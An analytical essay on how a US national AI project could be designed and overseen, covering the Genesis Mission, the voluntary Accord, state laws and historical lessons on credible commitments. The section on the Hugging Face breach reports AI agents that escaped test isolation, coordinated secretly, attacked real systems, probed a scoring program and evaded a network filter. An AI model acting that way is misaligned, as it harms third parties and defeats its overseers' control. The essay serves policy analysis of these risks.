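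The Genesis Mission is small compared with Apollo and the Manhattan Project, the programmes it is likened to. Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, about a twentieth of what a project on that scale would cost in a single year. Companies and other partners have promised another $2.5 billion, partly in computing time and access to models, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Both houses of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate committee's draft would allow about $468 million for work on Genesis. The department's temporary funding was due to run out on 11 December.

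Gil has denied reports that his office takes money from other research to pay for the mission (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). He told Axios that the mission needs a bipartisan law to survive political change (*Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026). He is probably right, since a later president could end the mission with another executive order. The Axios article also describes a $1 billion information-sharing partnership with Japan, which would also be safer if Congress had approved it.

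### A customer of the frontier companies

Under the Genesis Mission, the government chooses which scientific problems to fund, but private companies still decide which frontier models to build, so the project does not centralize frontier AI. The order does not limit what companies may train, let the government direct their research, or give the Energy Department priority over their chips.

The Genesis Mission depends on private AI companies. Twenty-four signed up as partners, and Briefly's *Inside the White House meeting on its AI Genesis Mission* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft among them. Anthropic takes part even though the Pentagon has excluded it from its supply chain. A presentation by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) describes models that combine "frontier industry capability" with the Energy Department's expertise. Frontier development would continue almost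 unchanged if the government closed the mission, but the mission's scientists would lose their most capable general models if the companies withdrew.

A later government could still build on Genesis. Jeremie and Edouard Harris suggested that the Energy Department own a national AI project. Genesis has given the department contracts with the leading companies, a system for vetting users, and practice in connecting its laboratories. To turn this into a national project, the government would need far more money and the authority to direct frontier training. It would need still more authority to make the project a monopoly.

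### Early access and the White House Accord

The government's checks on the frontier companies are separate from Genesis and mostly voluntary. Early in June 2026 Trump signed a weaker version of an AI oversight order he had abandoned in May. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that the signed order gives the government 30 days to examine a powerful new model, down from 90 in the draft. Officials see a model early only if its developer agrees, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) compares the scheme with the voluntary commitments that Biden obtained from developers in 2023. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order (Fortune, 2026).

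On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four commitments. Each company will:

- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use, and make sure they do not hack into other systems;
- give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems;
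- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls;
- appoint an independent committee of its board of directors to receive reports from all of them.

This closely resembles the way large companies check their accounts. American companies listed on a stock exchange have internal financial controls, an outside auditor and a committee of independent directors. The law requires these checks, and since 2002 a public board has inspected the auditors, but the Accord has no such law or inspector behind it. Kumari's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) adds that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories accept that it "may make sense" to turn the commitments into law over time.

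A company that ignored the Accord would mainly face embarrassment. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, can act against companies that mislead the public about their practices, so a firm that falsely claimed to have an auditor might get into legal trouble, but one that openly withdrew from the Accord probably would not.

The audit is also narrow. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends, so weak controls could pass if they worked as designed. Nobody in the four layers has to approve a training run in advance, whereas the board in Hastings-Woodhouse's design would. The directors on the committee also work for the company whose plans they would have to interrupt.

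The Accord had no timetable until 3 December, when officials met the companies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to hire its auditor and form its internal team by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they "will aim" to have held the board committee's first meeting. The Accord could therefore have changed very little inside the companies in the first two months after the signing, and nobody can yet judge how well the audits work.

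### The Super Intelligence Force

On the day he signed the Accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a definition within 60 days. In American government documents, "Super Intelligence" therefore no longer means AI far beyond human ability. For example, the Energy Department's October awards for "Super Intelligence" pay for ordinary scientific AI.

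The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, is likewise not a project to build superintelligence. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It answers to the president and the White House chief of staff and has 120 days to deliver a report, so the report is due about 1 February 2027. The Force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

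The Force coordinates policy. It trains no models, owns no chips and cannot license or stop a developer. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, so he knows the system of financial audits that the Accord resembles. His current job also gives him access to what the intelligence agencies know about foreign AI projects. But the president can dismiss him and Bessent at any time, and the Force reports only to the White House. It can help a president control AI companies more strictly, but it has no independent authority to restrain a president who wants to misuse AI.

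A second task force, at the Justice Department, has legal powers behind it but a different purpose. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* reports that the department announced it on 5 November, under a memorandum of 13 October. It coordinates investigations and lawsuits that involve AI, recommends priorities for prosecutors and is the department's main contact with Clayton's Force. The memorandum focuses on misuse by foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters. It also requires the task force to advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". The task force offers little help to an engineer worried about a training run at a law-abiding company.

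### The Hugging Face breach and the pauses

The events of summer 2026 tested how private developers behave when their models cause harm. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, in an environment that should have isolated them from one another and from the internet. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board OpenAI had not sanctioned. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

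The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not realize until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Anadolu Agency reported on 31 July that Anthropic's models had also broken into three real organizations, during badly configured tests dating back to April.

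Both companies then stopped some of their work. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. This method trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

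On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI started the large run, an agent in training got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. Reuters reported a few days later that the company had also shelved the October release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests.

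These pauses count in the companies' favour. OpenAI and Anthropic gave up time in a close race when no law required it, which is not what many predictions about racing would suggest. But they stopped only after their agents had broken into other people's systems. Competitors were free to carry on, each company decided for itself what to pause and for how long, and no outsider had to agree that it was safe to restart. OpenAI, for example, promised to resume after the September incident only when it was confident in its new safeguards.

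### Binding laws in California and New York

The binding rules written for frontier developers come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and covers companies that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The Act protects employees who report such dangers, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

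New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's April article *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Penalties can reach $3 million for violations after the first. That amount is trivial to the largest AI companies, though a public lawsuit might hurt them more by damaging their reputations.

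California's law can miss a lot because of how it defines a critical incident. The definition covers a loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly increases the risk of a catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and began in a test of hacking, so OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report the attack. Neither state's law lets an official stop a training run.

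The federal government may also weaken the state laws. In January 2026 the Justice Department created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the new task force has taken over its work. If the challenges succeeded and Congress passed nothing, the companies would be left with only the Accord.

### The private baseline and a government project

In 2026, outsiders could learn a good deal about failures at private developers but could do little to prevent them. Within seven weeks of the Hugging Face attack, the victim had disclosed it, OpenAI had accepted responsibility and independent researchers had published their findings. But before the attack, no official had the duty to ask whether the test was properly isolated, or the authority to postpone it. A law like the one Amodei proposed in November would fill much of this gap without a national project.

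The agents could reach Hugging Face because their environment had a way out to the internet, which the sealed sites that Harris and Harris recommend would not have. This is one argument for having the government do the work itself, but a regulator could also require private companies to run dangerous tests in sealed facilities, and the Energy Department could lend them some. A sealed site would not have stopped the agents from secretly coordinating with one another. Engineers in a government project would probably come from the same companies and use the same training methods, so they would face the same problem.

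Counting known incidents would not settle the question either. The public learned about the July attack because the victim was an independent company that was free to announce it. If AI agents in a classified project attacked another government computer, the only people who knew might be forbidden to talk about it. A government project with no known incidents could therefore be safer than OpenAI or just more secretive. No such record currently exists to compare, because no American agency trains frontier models.

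States cannot regulate the federal government's own operations unless Congress agrees, so if frontier training moved from OpenAI to the Energy Department, neither California's reporting duty nor New York's new office would cover it. It is less clear whether state laws would apply to private contractors on the project. Congress could write equivalent duties into the law founding a national project, but it has not yet imposed them on private AI companies.

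A national AI project would not necessarily have stricter overseers than AI companies have now. The administration that accepted a voluntary review and an Accord without penalties would appoint the project's leaders and probably propose its rules.

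## How the design choices affect one another

Founders who improve one of the six design variables can make another worse. The table compares the cases on each variable, with "not specified" where a source lacks the information.

| Case | Scope | Oversight | Legal limits | Sharing obligations | Security | International context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, to 1946 | Build an atomic bomb | A few officials; Congress mostly unaware | No statute of its own | Executive agreement with Britain | Closed sites and compartments | Feared German bomb |
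| Atomic Energy Act, from 1947 | State monopoly on dangerous material | Civilian commission and an informed committee of Congress | Detailed statute, silent on use | Small amounts for research, none for allies | Restricted data and background checks | Soviet rival |
| Congressional commission's proposal, 2024 | Race to AGI | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | China as rival |
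| Narrow project that trains and tests | First stage of training and safety tests | Close outside monitoring | Ban on all other activities | Near-best models for companies | Not specified | China's response uncertain |
| Project with a binding board | Build AGI | Board approves major steps | Statute for the board; use of models left open | Not specified | Sealed data centres | China as rival, treaty as fallback |
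| Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic | One company's model for military work | Courts, after the event | Contract terms and procurement laws | Access for the Pentagon | Clearance for the supplier | Not specified |
| Intelsat for AGI | Near-monopoly on AGI | Nine founders vote on major decisions | Interim treaty | Profit, votes and restricted access | Encrypted weights in pieces | Partners, and rewards for outsiders |
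| Open global investment | Companies build AGI | Host government and shareholders | Company and property law | Shares on sale worldwide | Staff vetting if the host requires it | Rivals may buy stakes |
| Deterrence by sabotage | No bid for dominance | Rivals spy or inspect | Not specified | Not specified | Data centres far from cities | Mutual threats |
| American bodies in 2026 | AI for science; companies build what they like | Voluntary audits | Executive orders and state laws | Vetted scientists can use models | Vetting of users | Incident channel with China |

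The gaps in the table can mean different things. The commission wrote a short recommendation and may have expected Congress to work out the rest, whereas MacAskill drafted a treaty. But Congress could fund the commission's programme without filling any of the gaps in it.

Most of the designs also cover who builds the models in more detail than what officials may do with them. MacAskill's draft for Forethought is a partial exception, because it includes a promise not to use AI to persecute people at home. However, it makes enforcement of the treaty a major decision, which cannot pass without American votes. The United States, the most powerful member, could therefore veto any action against itself.

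### Five interactions

Secrecy weakens oversight because people who could judge a project's risks do not know what to ask. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's lack of caution on wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress. She cites as an example the Trinity test of July 1945, the first atomic explosion, which went ahead despite a small perceived risk that it would ignite the atmosphere. The physicists had calculated that this was practically impossible, and they were right. But hardly anyone outside the project could check the calculation, or ask whether any such risk was still justified two months after Germany surrendered. A board with security clearances would oversee a project better than Congress did in 1945, but outsiders who might notice a mistake would still be unable to help.

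A monopoly weakens legal limits because a law has little effect unless somebody notices a breach and has a reason to complain. In the Pentagon dispute, that somebody was Anthropic, which refused two uses of its model and then sued the government. Merging the laboratories would leave no company able to do this, and Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the project may already have drafted most of the laboratories' employees. The more of the industry a project absorbs, the fewer qualified people remain outside it to sit on the board, work for an inspector or testify before a judge.

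Sharing weakens security most when it gives others something they can copy. In MacAskill's international project, a country that receives profits needs to see only the accounts. To vote sensibly on deploying a model, it also needs test results, which describe what the model can do but don't let anyone run it. Customers who buy access might learn enough from a model's answers to imitate it, although the project can cut them off. A country with usable weights can keep the model permanently, so MacAskill would give each founder only an encrypted piece of the weights.

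Unfortunately, the things safest to share are also the easiest to take back, whereas a partner with usable weights could leave and develop them alone. Federations face a similar problem. *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (de Figueiredo and Weingast, 1997) describes two dilemmas that every federation has to solve: how to stop the centre from overwhelming its members, and how to stop the members from taking the benefits without cooperating.

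A hostile international context makes a right to pause harder to use. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects the government to start a national project after frightening demonstrations of AI, perhaps a model that helps novices make biological weapons, convince it that AI is a decisive military technology. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rules, a model with that ability would be a reason to stop training. Officials who started a project because of one such result would find it hard to stop training because of the next.

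Fear of a rival could influence the board even if nobody pressured its members. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that worries about competitiveness could affect how much risk they tolerate. *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, by the AI Futures Project (the group behind *AI 2027*), says it is unclear how a government committed to racing China could get out of the race. One way out would be to win a decisive advantage and impose terms on everyone else.

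A narrow scope makes every other check easier. If the law forbids a project to do anything except train and test models, as Hadshar and Davidson suggested in work for Forethought, an inspector who finds it paying for political advertisements has found a breach and doesn't need to investigate anyone's motives. A project with orders to win a race could defend the same advertisements as part of its mission. The board of a narrow project would also make fewer kinds of decision, and rivals would have less to fear from it. But somebody else has to do the work that the project may not do, and in this case several companies would receive models close to the best, which would make security harder.

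### An invented chain of checks

Because the design choices interact, a change that looks like a large improvement by itself can bring no overall benefit if it makes another part of the project worse. Suppose a model develops a dangerous ability. The project stops the danger only if someone reports it, the report reaches the board, the board votes to stop and the staff obey. The figures in this table are invented. Each is the chance that a step happens if the step before it has happened, so multiplying the four gives the chance that the project stops the danger.

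| Step | Original project | Firmer board | Firmer board and more secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reports the danger | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| The report reaches the board | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The board votes to stop | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The staff obey | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| All four happen | 32% | 58% | 19% |

The firmer board nearly doubles the chance of stopping the danger. But if extra secrecy cuts the chance of a report to 0.3, perhaps because engineers see only fragments of the work or fear losing their clearances, the project is worse off than at the start. Founders who had to accept more secrecy in return for a firmer board would gain only if the chance of a report stayed above 0.5.

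The steps may also affect each other. If secrecy let only the most alarming reports reach the board, the board might vote to stop more often. This would not help much, because even a board that always voted to stop would raise the total only from 19 to 22 per cent.

A second reporting channel would do more. If two independent channels each worked 30 per cent of the time, at least one would work 51 per cent of the time, and the total would return to 33 per cent. Real channels are rarely independent, since an engineer who expects retaliation may avoid both.

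Reducing the number of steps needed to halt a training run also helps. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any engineer halt a run through a single contact person, so the first halt would need only a report from the engineer and compliance from the contact. If each step had a 90 per cent chance of success, the halt would work 81 per cent of the time, though the board would still decide whether it lasted. If the chance of a report were only 30 per cent, the success rate would fall to 27 per cent.

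The example assumes that the staff keep obeying the board at the same rate however powerful the project becomes. That rate may be the least realistic figure in the table.

### Promises that a powerful project might break

A commitment is credible if others have good reason to believe its maker will keep it. A national AI project would make most of its commitments early, when it needed money from Congress, chips from companies and perhaps help from allies, but it would have to keep them later, when it might no longer need any of these.

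Lenders to England's Stuart kings had the same problem, as North and Weingast (1989) describe in *Constitutions and Commitment*. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. At the end of the year he paid the interest but kept the principal and made the lenders renew the loan, which the Crown did not repay until 1628.

A king who hoped to borrow again had some reason to repay his debts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that good credit is worth 10 a year to him, while defaulting gains him 50 at once and ends his credit. If he values each year at 90 per cent of the year before, his future credit is worth 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 and so on, for a total of 90, so he repays. If a war for survival makes him value each year at only half the year before, his future credit is worth 10, so he defaults. North and Weingast point to a long history of rulers who broke their agreements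 under the strain of major wars.

An AI project could fail this test in two ways. A race could make the project's leaders as impatient as a king at war, and AGI could greatly increase what they would gain by breaking a promise. Even the patient king would default if he gained 200 from it instead of 50.

After Parliament removed James II in the Glorious Revolution of 1688, it stopped relying on the king's reputation and made the consequences of breaking promises more serious. The table's English examples come from North and Weingast, and its other two columns apply their reasoning to AI.

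| Device | England after 1688 | Possible version for an AI project | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several vetoes | The king needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan | Congress and the board must both agree to any wider use of the models | One faction controls both |
| Control of money | Parliament approved taxes and audited spending | Congress releases funds in stages, after independent audits | The project earns its own income |
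| Independent judges | The king could no longer dismiss them at will | Judges with clearances and technical advisers | Officials ignore the ruling |
| A third party that loses at once | The Bank of England would have had to stop payments if the government stopped paying it | Chip and electricity contracts that lapse without the board's approval | The project owns enough of both |
| Threat of removal | Parliament's side had dethroned two kings | Impeachment, and prosecution of officials who break the law | AI does the work of those who would refuse to help |

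Government borrowing grew more than tenfold between 1688 and 1697, which North and Weingast treat as evidence that lenders now trusted the Crown. Parliament had also agreed to raise enough tax to put the government's finances in order, so the limits on the king may not fully explain the increase. But the taxes help explain why the arrangement lasted, because they paid for King William's war against France and so gave him a benefit from a settlement that restricted him. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* lists such mutual benefit as one of three conditions for a constitution that enforces itself. The others are clear limits that everyone knows about and benefits for all the politically important groups. An AI project's leaders would likewise have more reason to respect a board if its approval also released the next year's money.

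A veto also needs protection from the person it restrains. In the 1680s the Crown rewrote the charters of towns that elected members of Parliament. Those towns then elected 104 members, only one of them from the opposition Whigs. Similarly, a president who could fill an AI board with loyal members would not have to abolish it to avoid its veto.

Political scientists disagree about what makes rulers obey such rules. Weingast argues in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* that officials respect limits when it is in their interest, and that citizens can make it so if they coordinate to defend their rights. *The Administrative Foundations of Self-Enforcing Constitutions* objects that constitutional rules often have no effect, and that rulers have historically been restrained by their need for administrators to carry out their policies.

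A secret, highly automated AI project could escape the restraints that citizens and administrators provide. Citizens cannot unite against a breach they never hear about, and AI could replace the administrators. Founders could protect citizens' ability to resist by publishing the project's limits, even if its methods stay secret. They could preserve the restraint administrators provide by requiring people to carry out certain steps, such as moving the weights or giving a model new permissions.

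### Whether any promise survives a decisive advantage

All of these devices might fail if a project gave its leaders a decisive strategic advantage, because nobody would be strong enough to punish them for breaking a promise. English history supports this objection, since North and Weingast think the Stuarts' opponents would probably have failed if the Crown had had a standing army, as the kings of France and Spain did.

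*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One difficulty is that a penalty for breaking a promise of restraint may look severe today but trivial after AI has transformed the economy. Another is that the officials who made the promise may leave, or may become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. A government that had always planned to break the promise could also behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending.

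Public promises are especially weak in this situation. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for deceiving a foreign adversary if the deception seemed to benefit the United States. Voters would have more reason to punish a broken promise to themselves, provided they found out and could still vote. The penalties could also grow with the project. A $1 billion fine might soon be trivial for it, but a tenth of its equity or computing power would be a larger loss as the project grew.

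It may be better to remove the United States' option of destroying its adversaries than to punish its use. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantees" for actions that would make such destruction difficult or impossible. Their more speculative ideas include escrow and systems that degrade automatically. They think a credible promise would be hard to make if the United States were certain to be the only country to gain such power, though several policies combined with technical breakthroughs might make one possible.

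They also doubt that the worst case will happen, partly because other states might still be able to retaliate. An adversary that is unsure about American power and intentions needs only enough reassurance to make war look like the worse choice, and the promise has to last only until the balance of power changes.

This is more comforting for China than for Americans. A nuclear-armed state can threaten retaliation and might catch up in AI, but citizens whose own government had captured the project could do neither. The devices are most useful to those citizens early, while the project still depends on other people. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) similarly argue that AI regulation in general often arrives after developers have made the most important design choices.

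Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first AGI project might evolve into a world government, and favours an explicitly temporary arrangement partly for that reason. An expiry date helps because the project then has to ask for new authority. Without one, its opponents would have to get its existing authority revoked. Congress could make that authority expire before each much larger training run, while refusing to renew it would still have an effect.

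### What a proposal has to answer

Anyone judging a proposal for a national AI project should start with the questions on which most of the others depend:

1. What may the project do, and may anyone else train comparable models? The answer determines how much work every other check has to do, and whether any competitor remains to refuse an order or expose misconduct.
2. Who outside the project can stop it, and why would it obey once it was powerful? If nobody can, the remaining rules are only advice.
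3. How would that person or body learn of a danger? This comes next because a board can act only on what reaches it. The answer also limits how much secrecy the project can afford.
4. How could the project pause while a rival continued? It might rely on a measured lead, inspections or an agreement. Without any of these, a board might have the right to stop the work and never dare to use it.
5. What may officials do with the finished models, and who could take them to court? A board that approves training does not settle this. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants leaders to plan from the beginning for what happens after AGI, including how to use any advantage without violence and without taking away other countries' sovereignty. If that proves impossible, she would have them turn to diplomacy.
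6. Who receives profits, votes and access, and what could they do if the project took these back? This can matter enormously to the people left out, but founders can correct an unfair share later more easily than they can recover stolen weights or regain control of the project. Any plan to share the weights themselves belongs with the first question, because nobody can reverse it.

The order of the questions depends partly on which danger seems greatest. Someone who fears dictatorship more than AI takeover might move the fifth question to second, since a board that judges only technical safety would do little to prevent a coup. Scope would still come first, because a project with fewer powers leaves less power for a would-be dictator or a misaligned AI to misuse.
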